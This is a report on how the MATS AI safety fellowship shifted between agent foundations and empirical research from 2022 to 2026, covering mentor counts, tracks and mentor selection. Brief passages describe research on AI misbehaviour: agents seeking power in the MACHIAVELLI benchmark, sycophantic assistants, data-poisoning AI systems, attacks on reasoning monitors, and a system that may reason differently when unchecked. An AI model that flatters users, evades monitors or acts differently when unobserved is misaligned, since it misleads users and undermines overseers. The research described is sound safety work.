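# How AI safety training programs shifted between agent foundations and empirical research, 2022–2026

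## Research training programs in AI safety and the kinds of work they teach

AI safety is research on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment, its technical core, is the problem of building systems whose goals match what people intend. Much of the field's training takes place outside universities, in fellowships of a few months where newcomers work under established researchers. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs one such fellowship. Its public calls for applications, mentor lists and cohort summaries go back to 2021.

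That record is relevant to where the field has been heading, including whether the programs steered newcomers away from agent foundations and toward empirical research. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, decide and keep their goals, usually without experiments on current models. Empirical research gets its results from experiments on existing AI systems.

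### How a trainee moves through MATS

The basic unit of MATS is the stream, which consists of a mentor or group of mentors, a research agenda, and trainees. Streams are currently grouped into seven broad research areas, called tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy and Forecasting, Policy and Governance, Systems Security, Founder and Field-Building, and Biosecurity.

Applicants to MATS first fill in a general form, which takes an hour or two, and choose their tracks. Those who get through can then apply to any number of streams within those tracks, a step MATS compares to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, they may face a coding test, a work test, an interview or a request for writing samples. For the Summer 2026 cohort, the general form closed on January 18, evaluations ran through March, and offers went out between mid-March and early April (MATS, 2026). Some streams add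 a trial period. Ha (2025), a member of the MATS operations staff, advertised one in which about 32 candidates would do five weeks of online work and about eight of them would join the full program.

The research phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks and is normally full time. A mentor meets each trainee for at least an hour a week, and a research manager on the MATS staff follows the project and helps when it stalls. Trainees write a research plan partway through and present their results at a symposium. In Summer 2026 they received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing and meals, according to MATS.

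Trainees get their projects in very different ways. One cybersecurity stream assigns trainees a research direction. Abram Demski, who mentors in agent foundations, talks through his current research with his trainees and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. The largest arrangement, which MATS calls the megastream, opens with a session of project pitches from dozens of researchers at the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organizations. Trainees try some of the projects for about a week and then submit their preferences.

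After the main program, trainees can apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS awards extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the trainee's earlier work. In autumn 2025, it reported that 75 of the 98 researchers in its latest cohort were continuing. MATS estimates that extensions account for about 60% of trainees' time in the program, so for most trainees, the choice of stream determines what they work on for closer to nine months than three.

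Participants then move on to a job, a grant or a new organization. Research managers help with grant applications, and MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists employers ranging from Anthropic and Google DeepMind to small, theory-focused nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In August 2026 MATS also opened applications for a residency, which provides further support and has up to 30 places a year.

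### Growth, and the loss of a word

The program was much narrower at first. In December 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a student-and-faculty group, described a trial of its ML Alignment Theory Scholars program. Participants worked ten paid hours a week for six weeks under a single mentor, Evan Hubinger. Each wrote a clearer, expanded version of an existing piece of alignment writing, and Hubinger used the results to decide who could go on to original research. SERI gave no headcount, but it expected 10 to 15 of these posts, so the trial probably had about that many participants.

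Its stated goal was to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. When asked, the organizers said they meant work that would "reason about alignment from first principles" rather than run experiments. This category is broader than agent foundations. One of their examples was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a conceptual paper about how machine learning might produce systems with goals of their own.

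In its second call, in April 2022, SERI still hoped to create a strong alignment theory community, but it also called the field "pre-paradigmatic" and wanted to support many different agendas so that they would not all fail together. That summer's cohort, the first at full scale, had 31 trainees and 7 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2022* page features two experimental projects from the cohort, one on strange behavior that certain tokens set off in GPT models and one that reverse-engineers small neural networks. A page of highlights favors work that found an audience, so these projects do not show what most of the 31 trainees were doing. They do show that the program, which had "Alignment Theory" in its name, was training experimenters from its first full cohort.

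MATS then grew quickly. The following winter's cohort had 58 trainees, and the Summer 2026 cohort, the largest MATS had planned up to that point, had about 120 trainees and 100 mentors. In 2026 MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three, a change it announced in its first autumn call. By September 2026 it counted 631 participants since late 2021.

MATS changed its name in two steps. The call for the winter 2022 cohort used "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". By 2024 the name included an ampersand, which made alignment and theory two kinds of work instead of one. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research MATS Program 6.0 7.0*, a notice of about $3.4 million in grants, supports the "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" program. MATS then gradually stopped spelling out the name. The autumn 2025 call used only the acronym, but the full name still appeared in Ha's email signature that November and on the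 MATS newsletter page in May 2026. By September 2026 the home page used "The MATS Program".

The change in MATS's name is limited evidence of a shift away from theory. The name lost its theory emphasis years after the work did, when MATS was also adding tracks in policy, security and biosecurity that "ML Alignment" did not describe either.

### What the kinds of research are

Agent foundations includes the study of how agents should reason about a world they are part of. Textbook accounts of rational choice usually put the decision-maker outside that world, like a gambler watching a roulette wheel, but a real agent's own reasoning affects what happens.

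Suppose a forecaster must announce the probability *p* that a bank will fail. A gloomy forecast makes depositors withdraw their money, so the true probability *q* depends on the forecast. Say that *q* = 0.2 + 0.5*p* (the numbers are invented). The only honest forecast is 40%, because announcing 40% makes the true probability 40%. Theorists call this a fixed point.

A standard accuracy rule penalizes the forecaster by the square of the gap between *p* and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. If forecasts had no effect on the bank, the forecaster would do best by announcing what he believed. Here the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², and substituting for *q* reduces it to 0.2 + 0.1*p*. The honest forecast of 40% has an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing 0% lowers the penalty to 0.20, the minimum. So the rule rewards the forecaster for declaring failure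 impossible, even though the bank then fails one time in five. The false forecast scores better because it calms depositors, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied the general case in a paper that MATS's *Winter 2023* lists among that cohort's output. They showed that when a prediction has two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is bounded, one can design scoring rules whose best answer is arbitrarily close to a fixed point. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. The paper includes some simulations in a toy setting, but its main results are bounds and proofs, which did not require querying a language model.

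Other problems in the area are also self-referential. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of an online survey of alignment research, lists "tiling agents", the problem of how an aligned system that modifies itself could avoid becoming unaligned. Vanessa Kosoy's 2024 stream, described in MATS's *Agent Foundations*, sought a mathematical account of agents good enough to build provably aligned systems. The work needs an unusual mix of abilities. Demski says fit for his stream is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Someone with great depth in one skill and little or none of the other could still be an acceptable fit, but would probably struggle to produce or check proofs without mathematics, and might struggle to see which theorems are worth proving without philosophy.

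MATS's current Theory track covers agent foundations alongside formal models of trust and agency, interpretability theory and AI welfare. Some mathematical streams are further from agent foundations. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit, recruits people with strong mathematical skills through MATS to work on explaining how neural networks behave. Counting every mathematician in a cohort would therefore overstate the number of people working on agent foundations.

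The empirical side has several branches, and MATS trainees have worked in all of them.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. In one project from Winter 2022–23, Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of a model's neurons to find where the model represents particular features of text. In some cases they traced a feature to a single neuron.

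Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, from the same cohort, runs AI agents through 134 choose-your-own-adventure games and records how often they seek power or commit ethical violations.

Oversight and control research studies how to check an AI system's work and limit the damage it could do if it were untrustworthy. In one Summer 2026 stream, trainees defend against AI systems that poison training data. They also attack the methods used to monitor a model's written reasoning.

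Research on model behavior uses experiments to study how language models act and why, including their traits, the personas they present and how they respond to further training. In a well-known example, Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found that five leading AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear, and that human preference ratings probably encouraged this.

These branches overlap, and the sycophancy study could also be classed as an evaluation. The distinction between all of them and agent foundations matters more here and is fairly sharp, because the empirical projects need existing models for their data, while the forecasting theorem holds without them.

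### Fewer places, dilution and channeling

If agent foundations makes up a smaller share of a mentor list than it used to, the program may be offering fewer theory places. The share could also have fallen through dilution, where theory places hold steady or increase but other work grows faster. The fall could also go along with channeling, where people who wanted to do theory, or were suited to it, moved into other work because of what programs, employers or funders offered.

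Theory's share of places in a training program can fall even as the number of theory places rises. For example, a hypothetical program might grow over a few years from 30 places, 6 of them in theory, to 120 places, 10 of them in theory. Theory's share would be diluted from 20% to about 8%, but the program would train four more theorists per cohort. If only 4 of the 120 places were in theory, theory would have lost places as well as share.

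Neither figure shows whether channeling took place. The larger cohort would have 10 of 120 people in theory if 30 were suited to theory and put it first, but 20 of them took empirical places because theory had only 10. It would have the same share if only 10 people wanted theory and all of them got it. Channeling can also happen while the share stays constant, if demand for theory always exceeds supply.

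| Invented case | Theory places | All places | Suited to theory and put it first | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cohort | 6 | 30 | 6 | Baseline |
| Later cohort A | 4 | 120 | 4 | Fewer places, no channeling |
| Later cohort B | 10 | 120 | 10 | Dilution, no channeling |
| Later cohort C | 10 | 120 | 30 | Dilution with channeling |

A program that adds cohorts can train more people in theory each year even if each cohort has fewer theory places. For example, two cohorts a year with six theory places each train 12 people, while three with five each train 15.

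Dilution can still change a theory trainee's experience. In a survey of MATS alumni, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, slightly more than said the same of mentorship. In the invented example, theorists fall from one in five members of the cohort to one in twelve. But each theorist has nine fellow theorists instead of five, which may matter more if theorists mostly talk to each other.

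A mentor list is a poor way to tell these cases apart, partly because mentors take different numbers of trainees. MATS had more than four trainees for every mentor in Summer 2022 and about 1.2 in Summer 2026. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability stream, has worked with around 60 MATS trainees over the years, but he appears on a list once, just like a mentor who takes a single trainee.

A mentor's name is also an unreliable guide to the kind of work their trainees did. Hubinger was the only mentor in the trial that SERI defined by its distance from experiments. By Summer 2023 one of his trainees, Nina Panickssery, was doing research that led to a paper on steering the language model Llama 2 by adjusting its internal activity. Neither "theory" nor "empirical" therefore describes the work of all his trainees over the whole period.

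Published mentor lists show which mentors were on offer, but not what applicants wanted. Applications would show that, since people name their preferred tracks and streams in them. The lists also leave out what trainees did afterward, and a trainee's stream can be a weak guide to their later work. Thomas Larsen was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a branch of mathematical alignment theory, before he trained under John Wentworth and Nate Soares. He continued at MIRI, then left to found an advocacy group for AI policy. Treutlein, of the forecasting paper, now works on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but that figure doesn't separate theoretical from empirical work.

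Surveys give a better picture of what alumni went on to do. In 2024 MATS asked alumni of its first four programs about their careers, and 72 people (46%) responded. Those who had left the field may well have been less likely to answer.

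## What MATS mentor lists show from 2022 to 2026

Agent foundations was most prominent in MATS in the winter of 2022–23, when five of the 17 mentors in the program's call worked on it. The call a year later had none, although one eventually joined that cohort. Since then, no list that can be fully counted has had more than one agent foundations mentor. Theory more broadly shrank less and has partly recovered, mostly through theoretical work on neural networks and AI welfare.

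### Who counts as a theorist

The calls listed mentors' names but not their methods, so counting agent foundations mentors requires a definition. A narrow definition includes mentors whose streams are mainly about agent foundations and involve mostly mathematics or philosophy.

Five mentors in SERI's call for Winter 2022–23 fit that definition: Andrew Critch, Vivek Hebbar, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. Hebbar is the least certain case, because Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, later described the research that Hebbar and others did at MIRI as "empirical agent foundations".

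Under the broad definition, a mentor counts as a theorist if their stream's main subject falls within either of the two MATS tracks that have grouped agent foundations with other subjects. The agency track of Winter 2024–25 combined it with cooperative AI, value learning and shard theory. The 2026 Theory track combines it with formal models of trust and agency, interpretability theory and AI welfare.

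Four mentors are hard to place. Stuart Armstrong worked on value learning, the problem of how an AI system could infer what people want and apply it in unfamiliar situations. His methods were theoretical, but his subject was human values more than agents, so he counts only under the broad definition. Jesse Clifton is a closer call because he studies conflict and cooperation between AI systems using game theory, which is a theory of how agents decide. MATS calls this area cooperative AI, so he too counts only under the broad definition.

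David Dalrymple, known as davidad, works on provable AI safety. This involves writing a mathematical model of the world and a safety requirement, then proving that an AI system's behavior meets the requirement. The proofs concern the safety of a particular system more than the nature of agency, so his work also counts as agent foundations only under the broad definition.

Alex Turner helped develop shard theory, an informal account of how reinforcement learning could give a system many drives that activate in different situations, rather than a single goal. Shard theory is about agency, but much of his group's work has been experimental, and MATS now lists the group, Team Shard, under Empirical. Turner counts as a broad theorist up to Winter 2023–24, which may overstate theory's share of mentors. Rebecca Gorman, who worked with Armstrong, and Quintin Pope, who worked on shard theory, count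 as broad theorists on the same basis.

Neither definition includes Evan Hubinger, although SERI built its alignment theory trial around him in 2021. Including him would raise each of the first four broad counts by one.

In the table, numbers in brackets count the mentors who took part, where that differs from the count based on the call. A dash means no count.

| Cohort | Mentors announced | Trainees | Agent foundations (narrow) | Theory (broad) |
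|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 6 | 31 | 1 | 2 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 17 | 58 | 5 | 10 |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 17 (23) | 63 | 0 (1) | 3 (7) |
| Summer 2024 | about 40 | about 90 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | – | about 80 expected | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 57, unconfirmed | 98 | – | – |
| Winter 2026 | 46, provisional | – | 0 | at least 5 |
| Summer 2026 | 100 | 120 | at least 1 stream | at least 3 streams |
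| Autumn 2026 | – | – | 1 stream | 5 streams |

Some of the 2026 entries are streams because organizations such as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) enter as a group, with several mentors sharing one description.

### Where the calls and the cohorts differ

The calls for applications went out months before each cohort began, and the mentors sometimes changed afterward. SERI named six mentors for Summer 2022, but seven took part. It named 17 for Winter 2022–23, including Richard Ngo, who took no trainees past the online training phase. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, was not on that list but mentored that winter.

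A name on a mentor list did not always mean that anyone trained under that person. For Summer 2023, MATS, then called SERI MATS, announced Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, as a mentor, but Claudia Shi mentored in his place. One mentor that summer accepted nobody because no application met their standard.

The difference between the mentors announced and those who took part matters most for Winter 2023–24. MATS announced 17 mentors, none of them in agent foundations. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and other MATS staff) later named 23 who took part, though its summary gives the number as 20. Three of the announced mentors (Owain Evans, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris) had dropped out, and nine others had joined.

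Kosoy was one of the nine, so the narrow count for that winter is one. Three more, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, were theorists in the broad sense. Hoogland and Murfet work on a mathematical theory of learning. Oesterheld arguably meets the narrow definition too, since he co-wrote the paper on forecasts that affect their own outcomes. But Kidd described Oesterheld's and Clifton's mentoring as work on cooperation mechanisms, which puts Oesterheld in the broad group.

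Four of the nine late arrivals were therefore theorists, compared with three of the 17 mentors in the call. The Winter 2026 count is tentative because it comes from a list of 46 confirmed mentors that MATS had posted by July 2025, before most applications opened. Nobody on that list fits the narrow definition, but a theorist could have joined later, as Kosoy did two years earlier.

Its broad count includes at least five of the 46 mentors: Hoogland and Murfet; Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who study how neural networks represent beliefs about the world; and Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on AI welfare. Others may also do theoretical work, but their names alone aren't enough to tell.

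### The years between

The record is thinner from Summer 2024 to Summer 2025. For Summer 2024, MATS lists the research areas as mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, governance and scalable oversight (supervising AI work that people can't easily check directly).

That summary does not show that theory had disappeared. MATS's similar summary of Winter 2023–24 named only mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and control, although Kosoy, Clifton, Oesterheld and Dalrymple all mentored that winter. Kosoy also offered an agent foundations stream in 2024.

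MATS expected to accept about 80 trainees for Winter 2024–25. It confirmed that it had 98 trainees in Summer 2025, but the figure of 57 mentors for that summer comes only from Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site.

MATS had six tracks in summer 2025, none of them dedicated to theory. Five covered the monitoring and control of AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, governance and security. The sixth, on agency, asked how to model optimal agents, how agents interact and how some could be aligned with others. A theorist could work on these questions, but MATS justified the track by observing that models become more agentic as they scale, and it stated no preference for mathematics over experiment.

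MATS gives a different rationale for the 2026 Theory track, describing it as a bet that some of the hardest questions will "not be settled by scaling current empirical techniques". The track made theory a separate category again, but this does not show how many agent foundations mentors it included.

### The fall came before the growth

The narrow count rose from one to five, then fell to two and then to one. It was zero on the provisional list for Winter 2026 and one in the Theory track for Autumn 2026. That increase is too small to call a recovery, especially if someone joined the Winter 2026 cohort late.

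Agent foundations fell from five of 17 mentors in Winter 2022–23 to one of 23 in Winter 2023–24. Program growth doesn't explain the fall, because the number of trainees barely changed over the same period, from 58 to 60 to 63. Excluding Hebbar would make the sequence four, one, one, which follows the same pattern. Counting every borderline mentor as an agent foundations researcher would make the narrow column identical to the broad one, which also drops sharply in the first half of 2023, from ten of 17 to four of 15.

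Most of the change happened through turnover between Winter 2022–23 and the following summer. Eight of the 17 announced mentors did not return. Six of the eight were among the ten theorists in the broad sense (Armstrong, Critch, Gorman, Kosoy, Pope and Soares), and two were among the seven other mentors.

None of the five newcomers that summer was a theorist under either definition. Two of them, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous Janus, took a fairly conceptual approach but studied language models. By the next winter Wentworth and Hebbar had also left, and Kosoy's return offset only one of those departures.

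The lists don't show whether MATS stopped inviting these mentors or the mentors stopped accepting. In Hebbar's case, part of the explanation seems to be that his employer, MIRI, wound down his line of research, which would have made it hard for MATS to offer a stream in it. Kidd wrote in 2024 that he would have been glad to see the work of Hebbar and his colleagues continue at MIRI, and he mentioned MIRI's new focus on technical governance.

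The broad count recovered quickly. In Winter 2023–24 it was seven of the 23 mentors who took part, or 30%, slightly above the 27% of Summer 2023. The share then fell as the program expanded. At least five of the 46 mentors on the Winter 2026 list were theorists, or about 11%, which is more theorists than in Summer 2023 but less than half the share.

Four of the 17 mentors announced in 2022 were still on the Winter 2026 list: Turner, Evans, Neel Nanda and Victoria Krakovna. None of them fits the narrow definition.

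### Which empirical subjects grew

MATS has published figures on what its trainees worked on, but the units vary. The Summer 2023 figures count final projects. Kidd's figures for Winter 2023–24 and Summer 2024 are shares of trainees' research, and the Summer 2024 shares describe planned work. MATS's "evals/demos" category includes evaluations of models and demonstrations of what they can do.

| Cohort | What MATS counted | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations | Oversight and control | Everything else |
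|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | about 1/5 (mechanistic) | about 1/3 | – | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | Trainees' research | 44% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Summer 2024 | Trainees' research, planned | 35% | 17% | 27% | 21% |

Interpretability gained most in the first interval, rising from about a fifth to 44%, while evaluations lost share. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the units changed, but that change alone can't explain a rise this large. Rocket and colleagues reported that 52% of the presentations at the end of the Winter 2023–24 cohort featured interpretability. This figure is presumably higher because some talks used interpretability methods without having interpretability as their main subject.

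Nanda accounts for a good part of this. That winter he took 30 people into an online training phase and kept ten for the main program, which had 23 mentors. Those ten were about a sixth of all the trainees and more than a third of the roughly 28 whose work MATS classed as interpretability.

Kidd called Winter 2023–24 the cohort most dominated by empirical research up to that point, although seven of the 23 mentors listed were theorists in the broad sense. Interpretability, evaluations, oversight and control together accounted for 79% of trainees' research, leaving about 13 of 63 people for every other subject, which helps explain his description.

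Those 13 would have included the trainees of Kosoy, Clifton, Oesterheld and Dalrymple, plus anyone else whose topic fell outside the three categories. Hoogland's, Murfet's and Turner's trainees may well have been counted under interpretability. The mentor count for that winter therefore probably overstates how much of the program was theory.

MATS thought that interpretability had become too dominant. The changes that Rocket and colleagues planned included a shift away from it, an advisory board to help choose mentors, and support for governance mentors. None of the changes was aimed at theory. The plan for Summer 2024 cut interpretability's share by nine percentage points, raised the share for oversight and control by ten, and left everything else at 21%.

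In a cohort of about 90, the planned shares would mean roughly 24 trainees in oversight and control, up from 11 the previous winter. Interpretability would still have grown, from about 28 to 32. Everything else, including theory, would have gone from 13 to 19. At least four governance mentors joined that summer, and their trainees would have been among those 19, so theory could have gained or lost a few places.

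One mentor's rough count of the Summer 2024 list suggests that MATS carried out at least part of the plan. By that count, 11 of 39 mentors (28%) worked on mechanistic interpretability, down from about eight of 23 (35%) the winter before. The count does not cover trainees.

After Summer 2024, the available categories are too broad to track each empirical subject. Model behavior work has no category of its own in these figures and is spread across the others. The clearest recorded gains are therefore for interpretability in 2023 and for oversight and control in the plan for 2024.

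### What applicants chose in Summer 2026

Summer 2026 applicants could tick as many tracks as they liked on the first form. Of 2,203 applicants, 687 (31%) ticked Theory and 1,683 (76%) ticked Empirical, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. MATS made 126 offers, 36 of them to people who had ticked Theory and 107 to people who had ticked Empirical.

Of the 126 successful applicants, 107 had ticked Empirical and 36 had ticked Theory, so at least 17 had ticked both and at most 19 had ticked Theory but not Empirical. Those who ticked both may have joined either kind of stream, so 36 is not the number of theory places. If theory streams recruited only from people who had ticked Theory, they filled at most 36 places, or 29% of the cohort, and probably far fewer.

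Of the Theory applicants who reached the final stage, 33% got onto at least one stream's ranked list of candidates, compared with 23% of Empirical applicants. But only 36 of the 75 ranked Theory applicants received an offer (48%), compared with 107 of 147 ranked Empirical applicants (73%). Theory streams may have found more suitable people than they had room for, or some people who ticked both Theory and Empirical may have been near the bottom of an empirical stream's list.

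MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's choices with a central score for applicants. It reports that Abram Demski's agent foundations stream ranked 13 applicants, ARC ranked six, and Murfet and Hoogland's stream ranked five. Demski's count doesn't show how many applicants he accepted.

Ticking Theory also doesn't indicate that an applicant wanted to do agent foundations, because ticking an extra box took very little effort and the track included several unrelated subjects.

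### Inside the Autumn 2026 Theory track

The Theory track for Autumn 2026 had seven distinct streams. MATS describes the track's methods as "largely paper, pen, and proof" and asks for mathematical maturity, independence and clear writing about abstract ideas. It expects theoretical work to take longer than empirical work, and it expects many trainees to keep refining their results after the program. The streams vary widely in how well they fit this description.

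Only Demski's description names agent foundations as its subject. His stream studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems. A later version of the MATS track page states the question more technically, as when one learner with limited computing power should come to trust another. For example, a person may be able to check an AI system's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. A perfect record on the easy questions doesn't show that its other answers are reliable, because the system may reason differently when nobody can check it. A theory of trust would state what else must be true for the person to rely on those answers. Demski meets trainees one to one and also holds a two-hour group meeting that may include outside collaborators.

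ARC's stream, listed twice on the page with the same text, is also mathematical but focuses on neural networks. Trainees work in ARC's Berkeley office and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research.

Another stream applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics suited to models in which many parameter settings produce the same outputs. One example is a model that multiplies its input by the product of two parameters, *a* and *b*. If the correct multiplier is zero, every setting in which *a* or *b* is zero fits perfectly, so the best settings form a cross on a graph. The standard complexity penalty, (*d*/2) log *n* for a model with *d* parameters and *n* observations, assumes a single best point and comes to log *n* here. Singular learning theory derives the penalty from the shape of the cross and gives about half as much, ½ log *n*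 to leading order. A large network has vast numbers of such redundancies, and researchers who use the theory hope that the geometry of these redundancies will reveal what the network has learned.

That is mathematics about learning in general, not agents in particular. The stream also recruits people for experimental work who "aren't afraid to get their hands dirty with ML experiments", and it has separate entry requirements for its empirical and theoretical sides.

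The formal security stream is more mixed. It counts as theory in the broad sense for the same reason as Dalrymple's work, but a good part of it is engineering, and it asks for programming experience as well as mathematical maturity. Its projects include better benchmarks for the security of AI agents, formal methods for specifying safe behavior, and defenses with mathematical guarantees, such as randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which makes it possible to prove that small changes to the input won't change the result.

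Lee Sharkey's stream develops methods for reverse-engineering neural networks. He wants projects to at least draw on stochastic parameter decomposition, a technique for splitting a network's weights into simpler parts, only some of which matter for any given input. The technique has a theoretical motivation, but the work consists of taking apart existing networks, so Sharkey doesn't count as a theorist even in the broad sense. Including him would raise the broad counts for Summer 2023 and Winter 2023–24 by one each.

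The stream from FLF, the Future of Life Foundation, fits the track's description least. It is about improving collective intelligence, foresight and institutions in a world with many AI agents, and its listing doesn't mention proofs. For its work on human reasoning, FLF looks for people who can build software or manage products. For work on holding AI agents accountable, it prefers a background in law, economics, politics or history.

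The last stream, on AI welfare and moral status, is philosophical. Its main questions are what makes something a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and how anyone could tell whether an AI system is one. This work is foundational, but knowing how a system reasons and keeps its goals answers these questions at most in part.

On the broad definition, then, five of the seven streams are theory, and on the narrow one a single stream is.

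The later version of the page lists eight streams in the track. Demski, ARC and AI welfare are still there. The new streams include one that builds simplified models of how deep learning behaves, one on how AI systems could prove that their outputs are correct, and one from Shai and Riechers on how networks represent beliefs. Another tries to make models better at questions with no easily checked answer. It also lists acausal interactions as an interest, in which agents influence one another's choices by reasoning about each other without contact.

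Richard Ngo's stream is the best candidate for a second one in agent foundations. He argues that existing frameworks describe intelligent agency poorly when several agents are involved, since agents may model each other, merge or make threats. He aims to develop an account of intelligence that starts from many agents. He asks trainees for very clear and curious thinking but no particular qualifications, and plans to spend about two days a week with them in person.

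Demski's stream is less certain to run again. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists six Theory streams for Winter 2027, and Demski's is not among them. It lists more than 30 Empirical streams, including four of the six from Theory. Only ARC's and Ngo's are listed under Theory alone. If Demski is absent that winter, Ngo's stream will keep the narrow count at one.

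## How MATS chooses mentors and allots places

MATS picks its mentors first, gives each of them a number of places, and then lets them choose their trainees. The choice of mentors therefore largely determines how much theory a cohort can contain. MATS gave outside advisors part of that choice in 2024, and in 2026 it added a central review that applicants go through before mentors consider them.

### The executive's portfolio

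Through Winter 2023–24, prospective mentors applied by form, and the MATS executive team chose among them. Rocket and colleagues described the aim as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that some agendas might still succeed if others failed. The team considered how much an agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and how much research and mentoring experience the applicant had. It also considered whether the agenda could bring about a paradigm shift if the field needed one, which could favor a theorist with a speculative agenda over an experimenter with a safer one.

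The executive also considered effects on the rest of the field. A mentor who already had a steady supply of university students might gain little from MATS. Staff worried that, with about 60 trainees in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer" the field's composition. MATS recognized early on that it could do something close to channeling, and it saw this as a drawback. But it set no quota for any kind of research, so avoiding the problem depended on the executive's judgment.

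MATS did not have enough money that winter to give mentors all the trainees they wanted, so the executive compared the value of giving each mentor one more trainee, up to the maximum each had named. An experienced mentor might get a fourth trainee before a less experienced one got a first, but a new mentor's first trainee might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

Mentors then set their own entrance tests. David Dalrymple asked applicants to give and defend their favorite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, which combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. Neel Nanda asked for about ten hours' work on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. For streams in empirical machine learning, MATS also bought programming tests from an outside company, enough for 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, depending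 on the mentor.

According to figures Kidd gave in the discussion of the retrospective, 8% of trainees in the resulting cohort worked on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification, or about five and two of the 63 trainees.

### Twelve advisors and a score out of ten

For Winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and together asked for about 223 trainees, but MATS expected to have 80 places. It listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and ended up with the 12 who were available. These advisors came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of large AI developers, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

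Advisors scored each applicant they reviewed from 1 to 10 overall, stated their confidence in the rating, and recommended a minimum and an ideal number of trainees for the applicant. They also declared any conflict of interest. Most advisors concentrated on applicants in areas they knew. All but one application had at least three reviewers, and the median was four.

MATS's rule of thumb was to accept any applicant whose ratings from advisors averaged 7 or more. It also took some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its sample of advisors might be biased. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to the ratings of advisors who specialized in them.

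Only one of the 12 advisors on this panel listed agent foundations as a field. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, five on evaluations or demonstrations, five on governance or security, and three on scalable oversight. Three worked on cooperative AI, value alignment or agent foundations. Most advisors listed several fields, so these counts overlap.

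Only one panelist had listed agent foundations, so an applicant in that field with three reviewers got at least two scores from people who had not listed it. In a hypothetical case, the specialist gives a 9 and the other two give a 6 and a 5. The plain average is 6.7, just short of automatic acceptance, and the applicant depends on MATS's wish for variety. If MATS counted the specialist's score three times because of greater expertise and confidence, the average would be 7.6 and the applicant would be accepted. MATS did not commit to a fixed weighting, but said it mainly looked at averages while taking confidence into account. With so few specialists, one person's enthusiasm or dislike could matter a lot.

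How much the preference for variety helps theory depends on what counts as variety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), which explains his donation to another research program, Kidd estimated that about half of MATS's technical research was basic and half applied. He gave interpretability, evaluations and agent foundations as examples of basic research. By that measure, a portfolio could be evenly balanced with no agent foundations mentors.

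After choosing the mentors, MATS decided how many trainees each would get, using the advisors' scores and recommendations. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from its research managers and past trainees. It then accepted one latecomer because that person was very prominent in the field. Some mentors took fewer trainees than MATS had offered them, so it gave more to others and brought in mentors from a waiting list, again considering ratings and variety. The cohort ended up with 77 trainees, three short of the target.

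### Whether outsiders can check the advisors

MATS called this arrangement a "chain of trust." MATS selects advisors, who help select mentors, who select trainees, who often select their own projects. It published an account of the process so that funders and collaborators could trust it, but at first it gave only the number of advisors from each field and type of employer.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, objected that he learned very little from such totals. Knowing that some advisors had worked at an AI developer or were interested in control did not help him judge whether they were good advisors. He wanted MATS to be more specific or, preferably, to name the advisors, which would also make them individually accountable.

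MATS replied that it had promised not to name the advisors without their consent. It compared the advisors to anonymous peer reviewers, who can be frank without fear of reprisals, and the MATS team and its main funders to the editors, who are accountable for the result. MATS acknowledged that publishing the advisors' names without their ratings might win public trust while keeping the reviews private.

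Habryka answered that the totals still gave him too little evidence to audit the chain. He suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named publicly, and said it had helped even when the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, named only a minority of its recommenders. He added that anonymous peer review is fairly recent in science and, in his opinion, not very successful.

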